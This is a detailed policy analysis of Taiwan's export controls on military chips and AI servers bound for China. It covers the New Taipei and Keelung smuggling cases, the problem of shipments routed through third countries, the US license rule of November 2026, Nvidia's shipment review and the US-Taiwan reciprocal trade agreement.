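The lead defendant in the New Taipei case, a businessman surnamed Chen, used to be a salesman for a chip distributor. According to 曹 (2026), in *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴*, he learned there that the American chipmakers Texas Instruments and Analog Devices had approved the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's state weapons developer, as a buyer. Prosecutors allege that from 2017 Chen and others named the institute as the final user on purchase statements and forged its seals. The manufacturers then sold them high-speed chips that can be used in radar receivers, electronic reconnaissance equipment and jammers.

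The group allegedly resold the chips to Hong Kong, in some cases to companies that China effectively controlled, knowing that Chinese research units would use them for missiles and military radar. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) also describes Hong Kong as a stop on the way to China. Prosecutors put the illegal gains at more than NT$300 million (about $9.2 million). 曹 does not give the number of chips.

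The chips came from factories in the Philippines, South Korea and Singapore, but the defendants allegedly repackaged them as "Made in Taiwan" to get them past customs and the International Trade Administration. *冒名中科院購軍工晶片銷中 10業者牟利逾3億元遭起訴* (陳, 2026) reported that they also changed the model numbers. Tai Chih-yen, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, told the broadcaster that Taiwan still allows some chips to go to China, and that the sellers passed theirs off as permitted ones. A false model number defeats the simplest customs check, although a large AI server should be harder to disguise than a small chip.

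The prosecutors charged the ten with fraud and forgery under the Criminal Code and with money laundering under the Money Laundering Control Act. They asked for ten years in prison for Chen and one to eight years for the others. They said the exports had seriously harmed Taiwan's security and could lead the United States to believe Taiwan was deliberately helping China obtain military chips. Shen Ming-shih, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, told 陳 that such chips could make the missiles aimed at Taiwan more accurate and harder to jam.

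### Why the Foreign Trade Act is missing from the charges

The chips are on Taiwan's SHTC list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*. Yet 曹 lists no charges under the Foreign Trade Act. This is probably because, under the current notice, exporting these chips to Hong Kong or the mainland without a permit leads only to an administrative penalty. Kung's plan is meant to close this gap for AI servers, but the gap also covers chips for missiles, and it would remain open for them if only AI hardware were added to the goods controlled for China.

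The part of Article 27 on diverting imported SHTC to weapons production looks closer to the allegations, and it does not require a controlled area. The prosecutors may have avoided it because the defendants made their false statements to the manufacturers and distributors. If the defendants never declared a user to the Taiwanese government, they arguably had no declaration to change.

As in the Keelung case, the defense may argue that Texas Instruments and Analog Devices lost nothing because they were paid. On the fraud charge, the prosecutors could answer that neither company would have delivered the chips if it had known who the real buyer was.

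### What the sentences suggest about deterrence

Prosecutors want ten years for Chen, twice the maximum under Article 27. The Money Laundering Control Act alone allows up to ten years when at least NT$100 million is involved. Smugglers who forge documents and launder large profits already risk more than the five years reported in October, so Kung's plan would make the biggest difference to sellers who do neither.

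Judges may also impose much less than prosecutors request. GIGAIPC's fine was a third of the maximum. A third of today's maximum would be NT$1 million, or about $31,000. That is roughly a tenth of the profit that prosecutors in the Keelung case alleged for a single AI server. The comparison is rough, since GIGAIPC's shipment was tiny and courts can exceed the maximum fine when the offender's gains were larger than it. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of a crime, which would cost a server smuggler far more than the ordinary fine.

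We can infer little from the GIGAIPC case about how long an AI server smuggler would spend in prison, because a company can only be fined. The case also concerned Iran, which has been under international sanctions over its nuclear program. Judges might be more lenient about civilian servers for a Chinese retailer, or stricter because the servers are worth so much more.

Punishment was slow in both cases. The High Court ruled six years after GIGAIPC's shipment, and the chip sales in the New Taipei case allegedly began nine years before the indictment. Research on crime generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and the GIGAIPC case suggests that this chance may be low. Customs officers looked closely at the computers because the company had written "Iran" on the form. If Liu had sent them to Hong Kong from the start, the authorities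 might never have noticed.

Court cases do not show how many such shipments went undetected. A rise in convictions after the new controls take effect would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that Taiwan was catching a larger share of smugglers or that smuggling had increased.

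## Shipments through third countries and the checks companies make

According to prosecutors, 58 of the 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case traveled through Indonesia or Japan. The customs declaration for such a shipment normally names the next buyer's country, and Taiwan plans no criminal penalty for exports to Indonesia or Japan. The planned crime might still cover the shipment, depending on what exporting goods to a controlled area means under the Foreign Trade Act.

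### Declared and intended destinations

Suppose the ministry has put AI servers on the control list and made China a controlled area for them. A company in Taipei gets a permit to export 20 servers to a buyer in Malaysia, declares Malaysia as the destination and ships them there, but three weeks later the servers are running in Shenzhen.

If the destination is whatever the customs declaration states, the company has not committed the export offense in Article 27. Prosecutors could then prove the destination with the declaration alone, but the offense would cover only sellers who wrote "China" on the form. A seller who lied about the destination would be better off under the Act than one who told the truth, and prosecutors would have to charge him with document offenses, as they do now.

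If the law applies to the intended destination, the Malaysian address doesn't protect the seller. Prosecutors would have to prove that when the servers left Taiwan, he knew they would go on to China, or foresaw it and accepted it. Their evidence could include messages between the parties, payments from a Chinese company or delivery instructions for the next leg.

The High Court looked at the intended destination in the GIGAIPC case, where the company had declared that the computers were going to Hong Kong but meant them for Iran. The same reasoning would apply to a server sent through Malaysia or Japan. A defense lawyer could still argue for the narrower reading because Article 27 separately criminalizes diverting goods to a controlled area after obtaining a Taiwanese import certificate, so the legislature may have left diversion out of the main offense on purpose. This argument seems weak,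 because the separate offense concerns goods that have not yet reached Taiwan and so could not be exported from there.

| What the seller knew when the servers left Taiwan | If the declared destination counts | If the intended destination counts |
|---|---|---|
| They would go on to China | No export crime | Crime |
| They might go on to China, and he accepted that | No export crime | Probably a crime |
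| Nothing, because he carelessly missed the signs | No export crime | No export crime |
| Nothing, although he checked the buyer properly | No export crime | No export crime |

The company's permit for Malaysia would probably not help a seller who knew the goods were going to China, because prosecutors could argue that the company never had a permit to export there. A careless seller might avoid even an administrative fine, because his company had permission for the destination it honestly declared.

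The Malaysian buyer may also decide after the servers arrive to resell them. In that case, the exporter has done nothing wrong if he believed the buyer's assurances. Taiwan could hardly prosecute the buyer either, even if he were a Taiwanese citizen. Under Article 7 of the Criminal Code, Taiwan generally punishes citizens for acts committed entirely abroad only if the offense carries a minimum sentence of three years, and Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act has no such minimum. Prosecutors would have to show that the buyer planned the resale with someone in Taiwan or did part of it there.

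The bill from Democratic Progressive Party legislators would expressly cover shipments through third countries. If the ministry acts by notice alone, the courts will have to decide whether the rules cover them. The GIGAIPC judgment does not bind those courts.

### The American Super Micro indictment

A much larger American case also involves a route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. In March 2026, after the US Department of Justice had charged three people over servers from Super Micro, researcher Huang Cheng-han of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union discussed the indictment at a news conference. He said the three, two Taiwanese and one Taiwanese American, allegedly ordered servers with restricted Nvidia chips through a Southeast Asian firm. According to his account in the Taipei Times, the servers were assembled in the United States and went to Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian firm.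 Several intermediaries then allegedly passed them on to China. Huang put the transactions since 2024 at more than $2.5 billion, roughly 60 times the estimated value of the 74 Keelung servers at American prices.

The group's convener, Lai Chung-chiang, argued that Taiwan was in an awkward position because the people involved were Taiwanese and part of the case took place in Taiwan, yet its authorities could impose only a fine. He compared this with maximum prison terms of 20 years in the United States and ten in Japan. Lai blamed the administration of Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, for removing China from the controlled areas by administrative order. He wanted the present government to put China back and explain its position on the case. Otherwise, he said, other countries might doubt that Taiwan could control exports of high-end chips.

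China's status is the main obstacle to prosecution, as Lai said, but changing it might not be enough to prosecute exports that take the route described in the American indictment. The servers allegedly left Taiwan for a Southeast Asian firm. Exporting them would therefore be a crime only if the courts went by the intended destination and prosecutors could show that the exporter knew the servers were going to China. When goods pass through several intermediaries, some of those involved may not know the final destination.

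Listing AI servers would give Taiwan another way to stop such shipments. Because these servers came from the United States, an exporter applying for a Taiwanese permit would normally have to show any American approval needed to re-export them. Before November 2026, the United States generally required no license for an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Singapore, so this check would have done little to stop shipments through those countries.

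### The Legal Bureau's proposal and the ministry's answers

The legislature's Legal Bureau, which researches legal questions for legislators, took up third-country shipments in July 2026 and recommended that controls begin earlier, according to the Epoch Times' *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026). The newspaper's *防堵第三地轉運 法制局籲建交易前管理制度* (2026) described the proposal as a pre-transaction management system.

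Taiwan now examines a sale mainly when the exporter applies for a permit or the goods reach the port. By then the seller has usually found a buyer and agreed on a price, and the buyer may have paid. The government could check sales earlier, for example by requiring sellers to report large orders and identify the final user before accepting them. In the Keelung case, officials might then have visited the rented data center themselves in September 2025. They would have had no commission at stake and could have seen that the space was too small for 130 servers.

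Earlier control could also make prosecution easier. The Keelung defendants allegedly lied to Nvidia and Super Micro, so prosecutors have to address what those companies lost. If the law required sellers to give the government the same information and punished false answers, prosecutors could charge a seller with deceiving the government, whether or not a supplier had lost money.

But companies change quantities, prices and delivery dates many times before they sign a contract, and they don't like to tell anyone about negotiations with customers. The ministry would also need enough staff to read the reports. A minimum order size would reduce the number of reports. Nvidia and Super Micro already inspect the site for orders of eight or more servers, so eight servers seems a reasonable minimum to start with.

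Kung told reporters on December 8 that the ministry would guide companies beforehand, intercept goods during shipment and hold companies accountable afterwards, and he warned them not to count on luck, SETN reported. Guidance beforehand is weaker than the control the Legal Bureau wants, because companies can ignore it.

Two days earlier, the ministry had said it was "highly concerned" about AI servers reaching China through third countries and was working with the American authorities to investigate. Stan reported that several cases were under judicial investigation and that the ministry was helping prosecutors. It gave no details, so the Keelung case may be one of them.

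The ministry's 18 briefings in 2026 are the clearest example of its guidance. They mainly help honest companies, particularly smaller ones without export lawyers. They could also help prosecutors a little, since a manager who attended one would find it harder to claim he didn't understand why a customer's real identity mattered.

### What exporters should check

A seller first has to find out who will use the servers. The buyer named on the order may be a distributor, and a company registered in Malaysia may have a parent in Hangzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to check their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in China. Taiwan's permit rules rely more on documents from the buyer.

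A customer's stated use for the servers should fit its business. A cloud company can have a good reason to buy hundreds of servers, but the seller should ask who will rent them. American rules now treat large-scale rental to Chinese companies much like a sale to China.

A visit to the site can test whether the customer could really run the servers there. Nvidia gives a power consumption of about 14 kilowatts for its own eight-chip B300 server. The 130 servers in the Keelung order would therefore have needed about

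130 × 14 = 1,820 kilowatts

before cooling. An inspector can compare a figure like this with the site's electricity contract, along with its floor space and network connection. The Keelung allegations also show the weakness of such a visit, which is worth little if the inspectors themselves hide what they find.

Finally, the seller should follow up after delivery, even if the customer has promised not to resell, as Nvidia and Super Micro require. The seller can visit again a few months later and compare the serial numbers of the installed servers with its delivery records. This would not recover servers already sent to China, but it could stop the next order.

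Records of these checks could protect a company in court, but they could also hurt it. If employees noted that the buyer had no data center and shipped anyway, prosecutors could argue that the staff had accepted the risk of diversion.

The American standard is somewhat stricter. American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability of diversion, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. In Taiwan, prosecutors have to show that the seller actually foresaw the diversion and accepted it. The ministry could narrow the difference by making particular checks a condition of the permit, which would at least let it penalize companies that skip them.

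### The American license rule of November 19

Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department can add other countries. Eight of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Japan, which is not on the list.

The requirement also applies to re-exports, so a Taiwanese manufacturer generally needs an American license to ship a server with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Malaysia. Sales to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a local competitor cannot. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also has a conditional 30-day exception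 for goods already on their way.

Another part of the rule concerns data centers anywhere in the world that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A B300 chip has a TPP of 54,000, so 28 eight-chip servers are enough to exceed the limit:

28 × 8 × 54,000 = 12,096,000 TPP.

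It takes 95 servers with H200s to reach the limit. The 130 servers in the Keelung order would have had nearly five times the permitted amount. Linked data centers that work as one system count together toward the limit. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The license requirement does not cover online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which the bureau considers less dangerous.

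Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. That may explain why the rule took effect three days after its release, with public comments to follow.

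For Taiwan, the rule moves part of the checking to before shipment, as the Legal Bureau wanted, but the American government does the checking. Kung called the American restriction on transshipment the clearer rule at present, according to SETN. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. This gives Taiwan a reason to act even though it is not one of the five.

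At least two of Nvidia's Taiwanese server partners quickly stopped shipments to customers in Southeast Asia, and one refused orders from new customers there, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in 品傳媒's *黃仁勳風暴燒到東南亞！美晶片出口新規11/19上路 台系伺服器廠暫停出貨、三件事要注意* (2026). Some companies also checked customers and delivery sites more closely and stopped taking orders from small customers they didn't know. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA晶片轉運疑雲 美國擴大調查、東南亞供應鏈急踩煞車* (2026) also reported that suppliers had paused some shipments to the region.

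On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia (cited in 倪, 2026, *防堵中國繞道取得AI算力！輝達傳下令暫停向東南亞4國出貨伺服器*). The order probably stopped more shipments in a week than Taiwanese prosecutors could in a year, but it also held up honest customers. Small buyers without a long record will find it hardest to get their orders accepted again.

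### Nvidia's filing of December 4

Nvidia's own checks came into question soon afterwards. On December 4 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time. It said it was "re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with American rules (Morningstar, *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments*, 2026). It was also examining how the shipments might affect its accounts.

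The wording does not specify whether the products went to Taiwan, from Taiwan or between companies on the island. Nvidia did not say it had found a violation, and the review concerns American rules, not Taiwanese law.

The delay stemmed more broadly from "material weaknesses" that Nvidia had found in its internal controls over financial reporting, flaws that could let a significant error into its accounts. The company said senior managers had failed to report relationships and to set the right tone, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). On November 8, its independent directors opened an investigation into whether the relationship between Nvidia cofounder Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, broke American law or company policy. They have since widened it to possible breaches of export controls,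 and it also covers the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro.

Megaspeed spent almost $12 billion on Nvidia's advanced AI chips from March 2024 to June 2025, according to a December letter to Nvidia from senior members of two Senate committees, released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The senators asked about reports that some of the chips had gone to restricted buyers in China. According to the letter, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation. The allegations remain unproven.

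The senators also pointed out that a billing address can reveal little about where products go. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of more than $23 billion from customers billed in Singapore, 18% of its total, but noted that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". A company can invoice through Singapore for ordinary reasons, so the figure is not evidence of smuggling, but it does show why a seller or a customs officer has to ask where the hardware will run.

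The financial newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* that Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past financial statements but listed fines or penalties for export violations as a risk. The newsletter also cited a figure of $30.3 billion for the quarter's revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan, about 26% of the total. These customers are mostly manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers, so reviewing even a small share of shipments could affect many orders.

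The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. Coverage named Asus and Compal, and *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！仁寶、華碩入列 連已批准訂單也得重審* (徐, 2026) reported that even approved orders would need another review. According to Stan, both companies replied in stock exchange filings that their operations were normal and that they followed export control rules. Those replies do not rule out a request from Nvidia, since a large manufacturer can hold back some orders while operating normally.

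People in the supply chain said Nvidia shipments were not completely frozen, according to DIGITIMES's *鴻海、廣達未獲指示！ NVIDIA出貨傳按暫停、然供應鏈坦言「非全面凍結」* (2026). Foxconn and Quanta, two of the largest server makers, had reportedly received no instruction to pause or delay shipments. Kung said on December 8 that he had not heard of a delay from the companies or of an investigation from the American government, and called the reports inference. The accounts are consistent if Nvidia asked only some manufacturers to hold certain orders, though the minister would then have had less information about the holds than the newspapers did.

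Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1% on December 7, the first trading day after the filing. TSMC shares were down 3.5% during the day, and those of several smaller suppliers fell more than 9%, Morningstar reported. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, said the trouble at Nvidia was becoming a risk for the whole supply chain. The filing was probably only part of the reason for the drop, since the index had already been falling for weeks and Chanana also mentioned higher interest rates and doubts about AI spending.

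## The trade agreement with the United States and the reactions in Taipei and Beijing

Kung attributed the new controls to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed in Washington on February 12, 2026. The agreement does require Taiwan to bring its export controls closer to American ones. But by late November the government had not sent it to the legislature, so it was not in force and Taiwan had no legal duty to carry it out.

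### What Taiwan promised on export controls

The United States and Taiwan have no diplomatic relations, so their representative offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* for them. The export-control promises are in Article 5.2, and Taiwan made all of them.

One promise that closely matches Kung's plan requires Taiwan to issue "additional regulatory measures" to keep advanced semiconductors, "advanced computing items", machine tools and other critical technologies from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The article doesn't mention AI servers, but they are advanced computing items in any ordinary sense. Several other promises go further than the plan.

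| Promise in Article 5.2 | Situation in Taiwan in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New rules against the diversion of advanced chips and computing items | The ministry is still studying them |
| Administrative and criminal enforcement against export violations | For China, the export crime covers only 12 types of chipmaking equipment |
| Catch-all controls for national security purposes other than weapons of mass destruction | The catch-all rule covers weapons and military uses, but not other security concerns |
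| Controls on intangible technology | The rules cover technology only when it relates to goods |
| Consultations on restricting business with companies on American blacklists | Taiwan takes many names from American lists, but not all |

Nearly every sentence of the article uses the word "shall", but some of the promises leave Taiwan a lot of discretion. People can disagree about when an export control system is "effective and robust", and Taiwan promised only to cooperate and consult on the American blacklists "with a view to restricting" transactions. The enforcement clause is more concrete. Taiwan could hardly call its enforcement effective while a company can openly ship AI servers to Shenzhen without committing a crime, though the clause doesn't prescribe a five-year sentence or require a criminal penalty for every controlled good.

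Taiwan also promised to align with American export controls "in force". This probably covers later American changes as well as the rules of early 2026, because Article 5.2 doesn't limit the controls to "existing" ones, which the agreement defines elsewhere as those in effect on the day the agreement takes effect.

The article sets no deadline, which is consistent with Kung giving no starting date. Other parts of the agreement give Taiwan six months from entry into force to accept American cars that meet American standards, three years to end recruitment fees for migrant workers in factories and fishing, and five years to change its laws on labor unions.

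The article may also explain why Kung spoke in June of amending laws and in October of adding goods to a list. Taiwan promised regulatory measures against diversion, which the ministry can adopt by notice. It also promised to begin "necessary legal reforms" on catch-all controls and intangible technology, and some of those reforms probably need a vote in the legislature.

### What happens if Taiwan does not comply

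The agreement has no arbitration panel. If one side believes the other has broken a promise, it may review the terms and "take action in accordance with its law", after consultations if practicable. Either side can also end the agreement with six months' notice.

The agreement specifies consequences for some acts. For example, if Taiwan signs a new free trade agreement with China, the United States may terminate its own agreement with Taiwan and bring back its earlier tariff. Article 5.2 has no such clause.

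The agreement leaves Washington with plenty of leverage. Washington can still impose new tariffs to protect its economic or national security. Under Article 5.4, it will also consider how well Taiwan carries out the security promises when it decides on tariff exceptions and other favorable treatment. It may also consider Taiwan's cooperation when it applies its own export controls. That could help a Taiwanese manufacturer that now needs an American license to send servers to Malaysia.

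### The 15% tariff and the investments

In return, the United States agreed to a 15% tariff that replaces the ordinary duty on Taiwanese goods. The rate had been 20%, according to *法源置換下的臺灣關稅棋局* (2026) by Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research.

The investment commitments are in a separate memorandum from January. *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026), by the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan's government also promised $250 billion in credit guarantees, which cost it money only if borrowers fail to repay. Lien noted that the memorandum sets no clear time limit for the investments, but considered the terms better than those Japan and South Korea got.

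The 15% rate does little for server makers, the companies that the new export controls would affect most. Semiconductors and information technology make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to a cabinet statement in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). These products come under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Washington promised Taiwan favorable treatment under that law in the memorandum, but it had not yet announced its main semiconductor tariffs. The 15% rate applies to traditional industrial and farm products, which make up a little over 20% of the exports.

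### Why the agreement is not in force

In February the government planned to send the agreement to the legislature quickly, the Taipei Times reported. But on February 20, eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to impose the tariffs the two sides had negotiated over. In early March Premier Cho Jung-tai was still waiting for Washington to explain the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026).

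The Trump administration has since been rebuilding the tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. In July it set a 10% tariff on Taiwanese goods after an investigation into forced labor. On November 25, after a second investigation, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer determined that the manufacturing policies of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). His office proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan, which would include the 10% set in July. It is taking comments until January 5, 2027, and will hold hearings from January 25.

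Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the next day that the government would submit the agreement and the memorandum to the legislature together once this process had confirmed the 15% rate (謝, 2026, *美車何時進口零關稅？*). A vote is therefore unlikely before early 2027. Even then, the agreement takes effect only on the day after both sides have notified each other that their procedures are complete.

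For now, the affected Taiwanese exporters pay 10%, which is less than the rate Taiwan agreed to, so legislators could reasonably question approving the agreement. But scholars interviewed by 自由時報 in June warned that Washington might raise tariffs if the legislature voted it down, and that Section 301 sets no maximum. Greer's office has since proposed an alternative rate of 25% on all Taiwanese products if it is dissatisfied with Taiwan's consultations and commitments. The cabinet said it was confident that the rate would stay at 15%.

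Both governments have acted without waiting for ratification. On May 1 the United States capped its Section 232 tariffs on some Taiwanese goods, including car parts, under the January memorandum, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Products of Taiwan*. Taiwan's economy ministry can already use its powers under the Foreign Trade Act, and it would keep them if the legislature rejected the agreement.

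### Whether the agreement explains the plan

According to 自由時報, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Taiwan also wanted the controls to give the authorities more legal tools against smuggling, particularly after servers with Nvidia chips had reached China from the island.

The order of events partly supports Kung. Taiwan promised new rules on advanced computing items in February, three months before prosecutors detained the first suspects in the Keelung case, so that case cannot have been the reason for the promise. The ministry also cited the agreement in December, and Bloomberg's sources described the controls as part of the trade talks.

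The agreement has not been ratified and sets no deadline for Taiwan's promise, so it doesn't fully explain why Taiwan would act now. The Keelung case probably added urgency, because it showed that Taiwanese prosecutors had to rely on forgery and breach of trust charges, and it embarrassed a government that had just promised Washington effective enforcement. The American tariff decision is probably also a reason to hurry, since Taiwan would benefit from showing progress before the hearings in January.

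Taiwan has some evidence that early cooperation helps. Its tariff from the forced labor investigation is 10%, while the rate for Japan and China is 12.5%. Chang Chien-yi, the president of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, attributed the lower rate partly to Taiwan's efforts to address American concerns about forced labor, Focus Taiwan reported. However, the European Union also got 10%, so Taiwan's cooperation may not fully explain its lower rate.

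The two explanations are compatible, because the agreement calls for criminal enforcement and the smuggling cases showed where Taiwan lacked it. But they would lead to different policies if Washington loosened its rules. Taiwan would probably loosen its own if it mainly wants to honor the agreement, but it would keep them if its main aim is to keep powerful AI hardware out of China. The reported statements don't show which it would do.

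### Positions in Taipei and Washington

President Lai Ching-te's cabinet says the agreement secured very favorable tariffs while protecting important domestic industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trade deal with U.S. secures best tariff rates, safeguards local sectors* (2026). The government has been more hesitant about chips. After Taiwan briefly restricted exports to South Africa in 2025, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors but was prepared to respond if others harmed its interests, IntelliNews reported.

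The Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) called legislative approval the greatest challenge for the agreement because the opposition controls the legislature. The Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, expressed "grave concerns" the day after the signing and rejected Lai's description of the deal as a major breakthrough, according to Focus Taiwan's *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal* (2026). The KMT was talking about the agreement as a whole, so it could oppose its terms on American pork and still support prison terms for smugglers, or the reverse.

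Business groups urged the legislature to review the agreement quickly, as Liu reported in the DIGITIMES article *Industry groups urge rapid review to safeguard Taiwan-US reciprocal trade agreement*. Their support for a stable tariff doesn't mean server makers want the export controls. Asus and Compal have said publicly that they follow export rules, as one would expect from companies that depend on Nvidia for chips. Making unauthorized exports a crime in Taiwan would add a risk for their sales managers, but it would also hurt less careful competitors who sell to buyers that Asus or Compal would turn away.

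Critics who want faster action include Lai Chung-chiang of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union and Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from President Lai's own party, the DPP. The ministry replied that it must first consult other ministries and companies. That was a fair answer in June, but it becomes less convincing with each month the ministry spends studying a change it could make by issuing a notice.

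American officials have emphasized different parts of the deal. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *More Fairness for American Farmers, Ranchers and Innovators in New Reciprocal Trade* (2026), chairman Jason Smith promised to ensure that Taiwan keeps its commitments, "particularly" those on agriculture. Greer's office has complained about Taiwan's state support for high-tech manufacturing. It also listed reliance on inputs from non-market economies, especially in electronics, semiconductors and telecommunications, as a risk to American economic security, according to 張 (2026) in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*. The export controls would not resolve either complaint, so Taiwan could carry out Kung's plan in full and still have a trade dispute with Washington.

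### Lost sales

Taiwanese companies could lose business in China, but American rules already forbid most of the sales in question. At American prices, the 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case were worth about $40 million. Taiwan's exports in May 2026 alone were worth $78.48 billion, so the servers came to

40 ÷ 78,480 ≈ 0.05%

of one month's exports. The authorities surely have not found every smuggled server, but even sales a hundred times as large would be small next to a year's trade.

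Sales to other countries are the more serious commercial concern. Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia grew 90.8% in the year to May and those to the United States 47.9%, according to IntelliNews. These figures cover all goods and don't show how many servers went on to China. But Taiwan's trade was growing fastest in the region where American officials worry most about diversion. If the ministry examined buyers there more closely, it would also delay some legitimate sales.

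A Taiwanese official could answer that American restrictions on Taiwan itself would be worse, because they would hurt every server maker on the island. Under a Taiwanese permit system, a ministry in Taipei at least judges the applications.

### Dependence on American policy

By following American rules, Taiwan would give Washington considerable influence over Taiwanese criminal law. A shipment could become a crime in Taiwan because American officials had lowered a technical limit. *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, an article in The Diplomat, called the agreement "far more consequential than a mere trade deal", which seems right about export controls.

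American policy has also been unstable. In 2026 Washington approved some sales of H200 chips to China and later tightened its rules for Southeast Asia. The tariff that Taiwan received in exchange lost its legal basis within eight days. Taiwan could be left with permanent controls after the benefit ends.

The agreement seems to leave Taiwan free to set stricter limits than the United States. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to ensure that American controls "are not backfilled or undermined", meaning that Taiwanese companies should not supply what American companies may not. Stricter Taiwanese rules would not undermine those controls, so Taiwan could probably keep refusing permits for a chip after Washington had approved it, although Washington might object that the two countries' controls were then not aligned.

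### Taiwan's own security

The best reason for the controls is Taiwan's own security, which would justify them even without the agreement. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out using force to take it. China's armed forces could use AI servers to analyze satellite images or design weapons, and Taiwan would be the most likely target.

Taiwan already punishes leaks of its chip technology severely. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for industrial espionage against TSMC, IntelliNews reported. It would be strange to protect advanced chipmaking knowledge this strictly without making it a crime to sell the finished hardware to China.

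One objection is that most Chinese buyers want servers for ordinary business. A shopping website's recommendation system doesn't threaten Taiwan, and a ban on all sales would hurt civilian companies too. Kung's plan can partly meet this objection, because the ministry could approve safe applications. But the ministry has no reliable way to check how a server in China is being used two years later, and the owner can rent it to someone else. A general refusal seems reasonable for the most powerful chips, but the security argument is less persuasive for weaker ones, since China can get similar hardware elsewhere.

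The controls would not stop China from building military AI, because it has its own chip designers and its companies can rent computing power abroad. At best, the controls would make the hardware scarcer and more expensive, which is still worthwhile if the cost to Taiwan's exporters is low.

### Possible Chinese retaliation

When Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list in 2025, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the DPP's compliance with American demands would ruin Taiwan's interests, according to IntelliNews. Bloomberg warned in October that the new restrictions could anger Beijing further, 自由時報 reported. Beijing strongly resents the American chip controls and would see a Taiwanese law against the same shipments as an extension of them.

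China could retaliate by restricting exports of materials that Taiwanese factories need, or by pressuring Taiwanese companies with plants on the mainland. Either measure could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI servers. This risk is a reason for Taiwan to prepare, for example by finding other suppliers before the notice takes effect.

Retaliation would also do China some harm, because it still buys many ordinary chips and components from Taiwan that the plan would not restrict, and Taiwanese plants on the mainland employ Chinese workers. The plan would mainly cut off smuggled hardware, so China would lose fairly little legal trade. A narrow list of powerful AI chips and servers would therefore give Beijing less reason to respond than a ban on all strategic high-tech goods, and Taiwan could explain it more easily as a security measure.
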